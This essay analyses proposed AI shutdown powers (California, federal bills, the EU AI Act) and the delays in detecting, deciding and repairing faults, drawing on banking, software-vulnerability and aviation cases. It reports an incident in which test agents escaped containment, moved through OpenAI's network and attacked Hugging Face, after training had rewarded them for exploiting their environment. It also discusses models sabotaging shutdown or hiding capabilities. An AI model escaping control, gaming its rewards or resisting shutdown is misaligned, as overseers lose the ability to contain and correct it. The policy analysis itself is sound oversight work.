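In 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked experts for a framework that would balance safety with innovation, as the law firm Fisher Phillips recounts in *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* (2025). That request led to the report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, and the state then passed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

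Governor Newsom of California reopened the question on 18 September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that defeated companies' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It gave a state agency 59 days to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organisation, an outside body that the state certifies to check developers, would test the switch on an ongoing basis. The agency also had to consider placing these organisations inside the laboratories and requiring developers to report more cases in which they lose control of a model.

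The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified containment protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

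The demand for verification is sensible because a shutdown can miss something, as OpenAI's did in July. But the verifiers do not exist yet. Newsom has signed SB 813, which covers their certification, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for applicants. Routine outside tests of shutdown systems are therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

The cap may be harder to apply. The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If legislators adopted that definition, a company could avoid the cap by having a person approve each step, as Anthropic does with the research that Claude leads. The law would have to specify how much that person must understand. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised the state, co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits, which would test that understanding.

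For now these are recommendations. The legislature would have to pass them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The governor's summary does not define an emergency, identify the official who would order a shutdown, set a maximum length for one, or provide a route of appeal.

### The federal bills and the European power

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents that would count: unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction,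 hiding a capability from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that a loss-of-control scenario means a risky action the developer did not intend. That could cover many minor mishaps, depending on how officials interpreted "risky".

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gives the power to the Commerce Secretary and ties it to risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.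 For an emergency order, the risk must also be "present or impending", but the definition sets no number of days or minimum probability.

Trahan summarised a revised version on 19 November. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and on 2 December Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider SAFE the strongest of the current bills (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use.

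The European Commission already has a comparable power. Article 93 of the AI Act allows it to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply.

| Law or proposal | Who may order a stop | On what evidence | What stops | Length, appeal and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | The model | Open in the governor's summary |
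| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Systems that a company offers to others, in whole or part | Press accounts give no details |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90; a hearing and the federal courts; the Secretary lifts the order |
| FRONTIER Act, November | The federal government | A dangerous model | Unsettled until the bill text appears | Unsettled until the bill text appears |
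| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | "Serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Release, and more under emergency orders | The sponsors promise due process |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Action must be "necessary and appropriate" | Supply in the EU | No fixed length; the provider may respond, then go to the EU courts |

The EU's AI Act is loosely worded on withdrawals and recalls. It requires "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before the Commission requests measures to reduce it, but does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal or recall. It also does not specify who must approve a model's return to the market. A court would probably expect the Commission to have good evidence before taking such a drastic step, though no developer has yet tested this.

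Congress would also need to reconcile the federal bills. Under the July FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by order of the Commerce Secretary. If Congress also passed the Kill Switch Act, lawyers could argue, perhaps during an emergency, over whether Homeland Security was allowed to act.

Anthropic's own draft bill came to light in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale of 50 people or $1 billion, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a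 dangerous release than it is today. A narrow power can leave officials worse off if the same law rules out other ways of acting.

### When an order ends

The July FRONTIER Act deals with restarts in more detail than the other proposals. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip both if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer has met them or the risk has passed.

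The expiry dates protect developers from an official who imposes a stop and then forgets about it. But when an order expires, the model may run again whether or not anyone has repaired it. Federal Reserve staff had not finished their memorandum on Silicon Valley Bank 205 days after the letter announcing its downgrade. Under these limits, a provisional order and one final order would both have lapsed by day 135.

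Legislators could reverse the default, so that the restriction lasts until an outside organisation has confirmed the repair. This rule would have suited OpenAI's tests in July, which restarted after a day and a half with an untested fix. But while qualified auditors are scarce, there is a real danger that it would leave a developer closed for months waiting for an inspector. A fair compromise would set a deadline for the inspection and let the developer restart under close monitoring if the inspectors missed it.

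### Would these powers have stopped OpenAI's test?

The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to third parties. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

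The bill's revenue threshold creates another gap. A system qualifies only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so unless officials treated successive versions as one system, they might have no power over it in its first months, when people know least about it.

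The July FRONTIER Act goes further because it covers development and internal use. Unlike the state laws, it also makes loss of control a reportable incident without requiring proof of harm. OpenAI might therefore have had to tell the Commerce Department about its agents in June. But the Secretary could have stopped the test only after concluding that a catastrophe was impending. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were exchanging messages and moving through OpenAI's own network, which fell far short of evidence of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models because of the incident.

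The European power would also have suited the case poorly. The Commission believes developers' duties begin with the main training run, but it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. California's proposals might have covered the case, depending on how broadly legislators defined an emergency.

Most of these powers suit a disaster that is already recognisable, but the June alert warranted a smaller response. An order to halt one test for three days would have disrupted OpenAI little, and could reasonably be allowed on much weaker evidence than a 90-day shutdown. The FRONTIER Act already requires less evidence for its provisional order than for its final one, and Congress could add a shorter order that is easier to issue than either. The official would still have to know about the alert in time. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting limit, a report would not have been due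 until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

### Slowing development steadily

Some people would rather slow AI development all the time than stop it suddenly in an emergency. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight, which, according to Hashim and colleagues, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

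Computing power is the obvious input to limit. Developers use it both to serve customers and to train and study new models, so a regulator could cap the share that goes to research. Suppose a company's total computing power doubles every year and it spends 60% on research. A cap of 30% would halve its research computing at once. A year later the total would have doubled, the research computing would be back where it started, and it would keep growing as fast as before. In general, if the total doubles every *T* years, cutting the share from *a* to *b* causes a delay of

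*T* × log₂(*a*/*b*)

A cap of 15% would therefore delay the company by two years. A fixed cap delays progress without permanently slowing it, and the delay is shorter if the company buys more computers in response. To slow growth permanently, the regulator would have to lower the cap every year or limit the amount of computing instead. Better research methods could also get more out of the same machines.

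Limiting growth in capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but that growth is harder to measure. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 32-fold in 18 months. If a regulator held them to one doubling a year, they would grow 2.8-fold. But METR's reasonable estimates of how much Anthropic had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so companies and regulators could argue for months over whether a company had broken the limit. Computing power is easier to measure, but a company might label a research run as customer service, and auditors would need its records to detect this.

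A steady limit is attractive because it takes effect without anyone having to discover a particular danger first. It gives overseers more time for all five stages, including detection, when a shutdown power is useless. The company knows the limit in advance and can plan around it. Customers keep their service, and no official has to decide whether a stopped model is safe to restart.

But a steady limit on growth cannot stop an agent that is already attacking someone, and it slows harmless research as well as dangerous research, including safety work unless the law exempts it. It works better alongside an emergency power than in place of one. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If the limits on growth were among those, time horizons would grow roughly 32-fold at the current rate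 before the limits took effect.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His bill would permanently ban AI superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. Those who favored a pause might disagree about what should stop and who should decide when it resumes.

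### Courts and political misuse

A government that can halt a company's work before proving its case may punish a company that has done nothing wrong. A wrongful halt could ruin a product launch even if a judge lifted it within weeks. Supporters reply that bank regulators already act first. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank the day after the run began, and any legal challenge had to come afterwards. The July FRONTIER Act also provides for an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, followed by review in the federal courts in Washington. However, the Act's summary mentions no compensation for a developer halted by mistake, and it gives no deadline for the hearing, so a 45-day order could expire before anyone had decided whether it was lawful.

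Political misuse is a more serious worry. A president could threaten to shut down the model of a company that had refused a government contract or criticised the administration. Governor Newsom evidently takes such risks seriously. In a March order on state purchasing, he told California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a "supply chain risk" (Governor of California, 2026). If the designation was improper, state agencies would receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company. Newsom now wants California to have its own shutdown powers, which a future governor could also misuse.

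Under the July FRONTIER Act, orders must state their basis, Congress receives a copy of each one, and an independent verification organisation can supply evidence from outside the administration. These measures should discourage flimsy orders, but they do less to stop an official from protecting a favoured company by doing nothing. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary "for consideration", but the summary sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer. Congress could require a written decision within, say, two days, with a temporary halt if none arrived, so that a Secretary who wanted the model to keep running would have to approve that in writing.

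State powers are another partial safeguard, because a governor may act when the federal government will not, but their future is uncertain. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. That might have left California's shutdown orders in place but blocked its plan for independent checks on containment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a federal power to block models with a provision overriding state AI laws. Under the November FRONTIER summary, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal ones, as they could under the SAFE AI Act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

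### Rivals, customers and downloadable models

A company under an order would fall behind its competitors. At METR's current rate, time horizons elsewhere would grow by a factor of about 1.8 during a 90-day stop. That is a serious disadvantage, and it gives developers a reason to hide problems. But the risk of falling behind is a better argument against pausing voluntarily than against a law that applies to everyone, since a competitor with the same fault would face the same order. This reply is weaker for foreign developers, which an American order may not reach. They could catch up or overtake during a general slowdown, so a slowdown is harder to defend than a short stop after a specific failure. If a model's agents are breaking into a country's own companies, that country gains little by keeping the model in use.

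A shutdown may harm customers more than the developer. Lieu's point about AI controlling transport also weakens his case, because a sudden shutdown becomes more dangerous as people rely more on AI for essential work. His bill partly addresses this by allowing Homeland Security to slow a model down first and shut it down only if that was not enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use without affecting its customers. Halting OpenAI's hacking test, for example, would not have interrupted anyone's service. For models already in wide use, developers could keep an older version ready to take over, and an outside organisation could test both the shutdown and the switch to the older version.

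Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that people have downloaded. The developer can remove it from its own site, and a government can order hosting companies to do the same, but copies on private computers will keep working. The Kill Switch Act might not cover a model whose developer gives it away, because of the $500 million revenue test. For downloadable models, a power to stop matters mainly before release. The SAFE AI Act's tests would come at the right time, and so would the licences in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. Neither would affect models that are already public or that developers release abroad.

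## Is the time lost in finding, deciding or repairing?

An order to stop an AI model gives its developer time to fix it, but someone still has to make the repair. Most of the argument about timing concerns the earlier stages of finding a problem and deciding what to do about it. Faster reporting and continuous review help when the people in charge lack information, while automatic consequences and compulsory pauses help when they have the information but hesitate. Supervisors' judgement can help with both if an experienced person is watching and has the power to act. None of the five views includes a way to get more engineers or to fix a problem nobody has fixed before.

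In the invented case of the misconfigured agents, repair and verification took 33 of the 100 days. Even if the company had noticed the error, reported it and chosen a remedy within minutes, it would still have needed those 33 days. It would have finished in time to prevent a failure on day 80, but not one on day 30. In the latter case, only disconnecting the agents would have helped.

### The five stages at the banks and at OpenAI

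Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) appears twice in the table because its supervisors lost time in different places on its two main problems.

| Stage | SVB: liquidity and governance | SVB: interest rates | Signature: liquidity | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Start unknown; main findings in November 2021 and May 2022 | About 6 months, from the end of 2021 to June 2022 | Start unknown; findings by 2018 | Almost none |
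| Reporting | Short | About 5 months until examiners issued a finding | Letters often late | At least 41 days, from 26 May to 6 July |
| Decision | 16 months, unfinished | Under 4 months, unfinished | About 4 years, from 2019 to March 2023 | A day or less each time |
| Repair | 16 months, unfinished | Unfinished | 5 years, unfinished | About a day |
| Verification | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | No test described |
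| Longest | Decision and repair, at the same time | Detection | Repair | Reporting |

The stages overlapped at the banks. SVB and Signature were supposed to be fixing their problems while supervisors considered whether to force them, so the long repairs are partly a result of the slow decisions. The six months for SVB's interest-rate risk depend on the chosen start date. The table starts from the end of 2021, just before rates rose, but the danger could be dated from when the bank bought the bonds, which was earlier.

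OpenAI's repair looks quick because the table counts only the rebuilding of Artifactory, the internal service through which the agents had escaped. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, a fault that new network settings cannot fix. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats changes to training separately from stronger network protection. The first repair took a day and failed, and the changes to training were still under way in late August.

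These cases show no common stage at which time is lost, and three institutions are too few to settle the question. All three are also known for having failed, so they show little about how long each stage takes when things go well.

### Repaired findings that stay open

A bank can wait a long time for its supervisor to check a finished repair. The best recent evidence is the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a review of 15 findings at 13 large institutions. Six of the findings came from annual reviews that compare several banks on one subject, such as liquidity or cybersecurity. Examiners closed five of those six several months after the bank sent evidence of its repair, and the sixth after about six weeks.

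The other nine findings came from examinations of single banks. Six were still open, so the inspector general could not judge how promptly examiners would close them. The three closed findings showed no pattern.

Examiners usually left the final check until the next annual review, and three groups then had to coordinate before anyone could close the finding. The banks may have caused some of the delay, because examiners said they often had to ask for more information after the first submission.

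An inadequate repair could let the problem persist and get worse during the wait. A bank that had made a sound repair still carried a finding it no longer deserved. American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* notes that open findings can make it harder for a bank to open branches, merge or start new regulated activities. A bank that expects to wait for the annual review also has less reason to finish repairs early.

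The inspector general chose the 15 findings by judgement, from three regional Reserve Banks, and warns against generalising from them. The report gives no example of a bank that was harmed during the wait. It does show that verification can take months even when nobody disputes what the bank had to do.

The inspector general made no recommendations because the Federal Reserve had already begun to rely more on banks' internal auditors. This should shorten the queue, but examiners assess internal auditors only about once every three years. An audit department that deteriorated soon after a good rating could approve poor repairs for most of the period between assessments. The inspector general did suggest assessing the auditors more often.

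### What happens when AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Software security offers far more cases than banking. In 2026 AI greatly increased the number of flaws people found, but the number of people available to fix them did not keep up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a security company, counted 93,450 new entries in the public catalogue of software flaws by 9 November, nearly twice the roughly 48,000 added in all of 2025.

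Finding problems faster can make repairs slower. Suppose a team can fix *c* flaws a week and receives *a* reports of real ones, where *a* is larger than *c*. If it starts with no backlog and works in order of arrival, a flaw reported after *t* weeks has to wait about

(*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c* weeks

A team that fixes 10 flaws a week and receives 12 will have a backlog of about 10 weeks' work after a year. If a better scanner raises the reports to 20 a week, the backlog after a year will be 52 weeks' work. The team can avoid long delays on the worst flaws by fixing them first, but somebody has to read the reports to identify them.

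Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a similar case. Since April 2026, it has given selected partners access to the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, reports flaws to the people who maintain it, and lists the findings in a public ledger. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

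VulnCheck's own headline comparison sets the 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, which makes the record look much worse. Most of those findings are only suspicions. Anthropic gives these totals for 2 November:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Everything the model suspected, before any check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
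| Reported by Anthropic directly, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |

The two groups of reports add up to 5,087, almost exactly the sum of VulnCheck's two figures. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix, compared with 0.6% of all suspected flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly sound and partly a misreading.

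Even the 4% is hard to interpret, because some reports do not describe a real vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl may not be typical, but its results suggest that many unfixed entries need a response rather than a repair.

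The ledger also omits some fixes. In its glossary, Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched only if the patch arrived after the report, and VulnCheck found several patches that apparently came earlier. VulnCheck has traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Mythos to find flaws in their own products and patch them quietly. None of that work appears in the ledger. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Companies with paid engineers can evidently produce more patches, at least for a while.

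The gap between reported and fixed flaws widened over five months, and that trend is more troubling than the total. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to a copy of the dashboard's text posted at Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists. By November the number of reports had more than tripled, while the number of fixes had little more than doubled. Only 15 of those fixes appeared after 8 September, but Anthropic updates these figures in batches, so a few slow weeks are weak evidence of a slowdown.

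An unfixed flaw is not necessarily an urgent danger. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic (0.45%). This is only partly reassuring, because most findings are still secret and attackers may not know about them yet.

Much of the delay comes before repair, between the model's first flagging a possible flaw and a maintainer's receiving a usable report. Outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws the model had flagged, and Anthropic describes human checking as the bottleneck. Anthropic also paces its reports according to how serious a flaw is and how many reports the maintainers already have. An AI developer has the same problem when its monitors flag far more transcripts than its staff can read.

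### Deadlines for writing and installing a fix

People who find a software flaw usually give the maintainer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Anthropic follows this practice, with a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress, and reserves the right to change the deadline in exceptional circumstances. When the deadline passes, the finder publishes by default, which puts pressure on the maintainer and warns users, but also helps attackers if there is still no fix.

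This deadline had limited effect on the Glasswing backlog. Even with the extension, it had passed by early September for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. With 217 fixes recorded by November, at least 1,379 of those 1,596 flaws still had none, though some were probably duplicates or mistakes that Anthropic later withdrew. The deadline does not give volunteers more time to repair a flaw, and attackers may also know about it once the 90 days have passed.

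Governments set a different kind of deadline, for installing a fix that already exists. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and postpone less dangerous ones. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) lists four criteria for the most dangerous flaws: the affected system is exposed to the internet, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them full control. Agencies must fix such flaws within three days and, in the worst cases, look for signs that attackers have already got in. Tenable, a security vendor, describes a table of 16 tiers, which matches the number of combinations of four yes-or-no criteria.

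CISA's tiers let agencies that are short of staff time decide which repairs to delay. With a single deadline for every repair, they would miss some at random. The earlier directive set deadlines for flaws under attack and required agencies to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that it did not penalise agencies for missing the deadlines.

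Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new limits, so there is no compliance rate yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same day.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains what took so long. A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team devised several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team needed consensus, could not reach it, and repeatedly stopped and restarted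 work.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024. That is a little unfair, because they were trying to choose between bad options. They also had no proof that anyone could use the flaw to take over a server. That changed on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that Calif already had a small working attack.

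After at least 19 months of indecision, the fix took 71 days, within the customary 90. But the decision was slow largely because the repair was hard, and deciding became easier once somebody had better evidence. A reformer who saw only a record that PHP's developers spent 19 months deciding would be inclined to impose a deadline, which might have produced a bad fix. The foundation blames its decision process and a lack of resources. The security team is moving to majority decisions, and the foundation has hired more people.

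The developers had planned to release the fix on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th when Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. On the 21st, Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, released it early. Attackers could then work out the flaw from the fix before most users had it. The developers brought their release forward by a day, but could not have gone faster because they were still packaging the software.

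Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, before the leak, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Publishing a fix therefore starts a race between attackers and the users who have to install it, and many users will install it too late or never. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the patch.

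*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites to contain the threat. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) judged that mass hacking was largely averted. In *After Black October*, Lojo (2026) advised website operators who had installed the patch to check that it was working and look into earlier attack attempts before considering the matter closed.

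In November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the route about a month after the emergency release. The developers had worked on the fix for ten weeks and released it only a day early, so the new flaw is weak evidence of haste. It is better evidence that one repair seldom closes every route, as OpenAI also found with Artifactory.

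Speed did more obvious harm in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The update changed how CrowdStrike's software detected attacks rather than repairing a flaw. The company sent it to customers everywhere at once instead of trying it on a small group first. Releasing a patch in stages would limit this kind of damage, but the last users to receive it would be exposed for longer.

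### The records that would settle the question

AI developers could find out where they lose time by recording a few dates for every serious finding:

- when the danger began, as far as investigators can reconstruct it;
- when a person or monitor first noticed it;
- when somebody with the authority to act heard about it;
- when that person made a decision, and what it was;
- when staff contained the danger;
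- when they finished the repair;
- when somebody else confirmed that the repair worked, or found that it had not.

The record should also give the reason for any long wait. A decision may be slow because managers are protecting a product launch or because engineers do not know how to fix the model, and these causes need different remedies.

Developers would have to include unfinished cases when they report how long findings take to close. Suppose a company closes four of ten findings after 10 days each, and the other six are still open after 200 days. Its average time to closure would look excellent at 10 days, because the average counts only closed findings. It would be more honest to publish the share of findings still open after 10, 30 and 90 days.

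This doesn't require elaborate technology, but the records have to be easy to search. When a senior Federal Reserve official asked how long examiners took to check repairs after banks submitted their evidence, staff had to compile the answer by hand because their database could not produce the report.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, since a description of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Anthropic's ledger partly solves this. Before it reveals a flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can feasibly work out the description from the hash, but changing even one word would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

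An AI developer could do the same with its internal safety findings. If OpenAI had published a hash of its staff's observations in May 2026, outsiders could later have confirmed what the staff wrote at the time. A hash cannot reveal a finding that the developer never recorded, so an auditor would still have to compare the recorded findings with the alerts from the company's monitors.

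## How much delay to allow: late action against needless stops

With good records, an institution could see where it loses time, but someone would still have to weigh the danger of acting too late against the harm of stopping needlessly. Simple arithmetic shows which facts that judgment depends on.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a finding is true with probability *p*. If it is true, the danger leads to failure at a rate of *r* per month, and a failure does harm *H*. Pausing the activity costs *c* per month. Pausing during the investigation is worthwhile when

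*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Let *r* be 0.05, *H* 1,000 and *c* 5, with harm and cost in millions of dollars.

| Probability that the finding is true | Expected harm per month of waiting | Cost of a month's pause | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | Pause |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 5 | Continue |

A finding can therefore justify a pause even when it is probably false. The length of the investigation doesn't affect the choice, because the harm from continuing and the losses from pausing both grow with it. New evidence can change the choice, so a company might pause when a finding has a 0.2 probability of being true and restart once investigators have lowered that probability below 0.1.

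Containment is worthwhile at a lower probability of failure. If disconnecting some agents from the internet would prevent the same failure at a loss of only 1 a month, it would be justified at any probability above 0.02.

### From accepted risk to a repair deadline

Sometimes a pause costs more than it saves, and the activity continues until engineers have repaired the fault. If *a* is the accepted chance of failure before the repair, the deadline is roughly

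*T* = *a* / (*p* × *r*)

With an accepted chance of 2%, a probability of 0.2 and a rate of 0.05, the deadline is two months. If the failure rate doubles every *D* months, it becomes

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *a* × ln 2 / (*p* × *r* × *D*))

Using METR's 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons gives about 1.7 months. Both approximate formulas slightly overstate the risk, and exact calculations give 2.1 and 1.8 months.

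Growth in the failure rate matters more for slow dangers. If the initial rate were 0.005, the deadline would be about 20 months at a constant rate but only about 8 if the rate kept doubling. A deadline is only an upper limit. In this example a pause is already worthwhile, so the company should pause now rather than use its two months, unless pausing would cost more than 10 a month.

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure most of them for AI. Estimating *p* would require a count of similar findings that came to nothing, which OpenAI has not published for its alerts. Serious failures are too rare and too varied to estimate *r* reliably, and METR's doubling time describes the tasks models can complete, not how often they cause accidents. *H* could be anything from a few stolen passwords to a catastrophe. Only *c* is fairly easy to estimate, and the developer knows it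 best.

### How aviation engineers set deadlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has a working version of this calculation. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* tells engineers to calculate how many days a fleet can fly with a known fault before it uses up a fixed allowance of risk. If a typical accident would expose at least 150 people, the allowance is three expected deaths. If it would expose fewer, the allowance is 0.02 "weighted events", where a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one. Both allowances fall to a third of these values if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident.

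The handbook's worked example is an invented airliner with a control unit that can short-circuit. Nine short circuits have occurred in 8.64 million flight hours. The fleet has 562 aircraft, each flying 2.1 hours a day, so another should occur about every 27 months. Suppose one short circuit in 50 would destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard. The fleet would then use up the 0.02 allowance in 27 months and the stricter one in 9 months.

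Under the handbook, the result is a maximum, and repairs should happen as soon as reasonably practical. The handbook has a separate method for parts that wear out and so fail at a higher rate as they age. It also sets a level of individual risk, one fatal injury per 100,000 flight hours, above which an airliner should not carry passengers for any period. These are guidelines and do not compel the FAA to act.

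### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both cases, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a sensor gave false readings. Eight days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. It expected Boeing to have a permanent fix by July 2019.

On 3 December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes this as one crash every two years and accuses the FAA of gambling with the public's safety.

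The committee's figure overstates the immediate danger. The estimate was for 4,800 aircraft, but there were only about 240 at the time of the first crash and 387 at the time of the second. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the FAA's estimate implied roughly a 2% chance of another crash before July.

That was still more than the draft handbook allowed. On the same assumptions, expected deaths would have reached one, the allowance after a first catastrophe, in early February 2019, and three in early May. The second crash came on 10 March. FAA engineers may have been using different limits in 2018, but grounding the aircraft when the stricter allowance ran out would have prevented the second crash.

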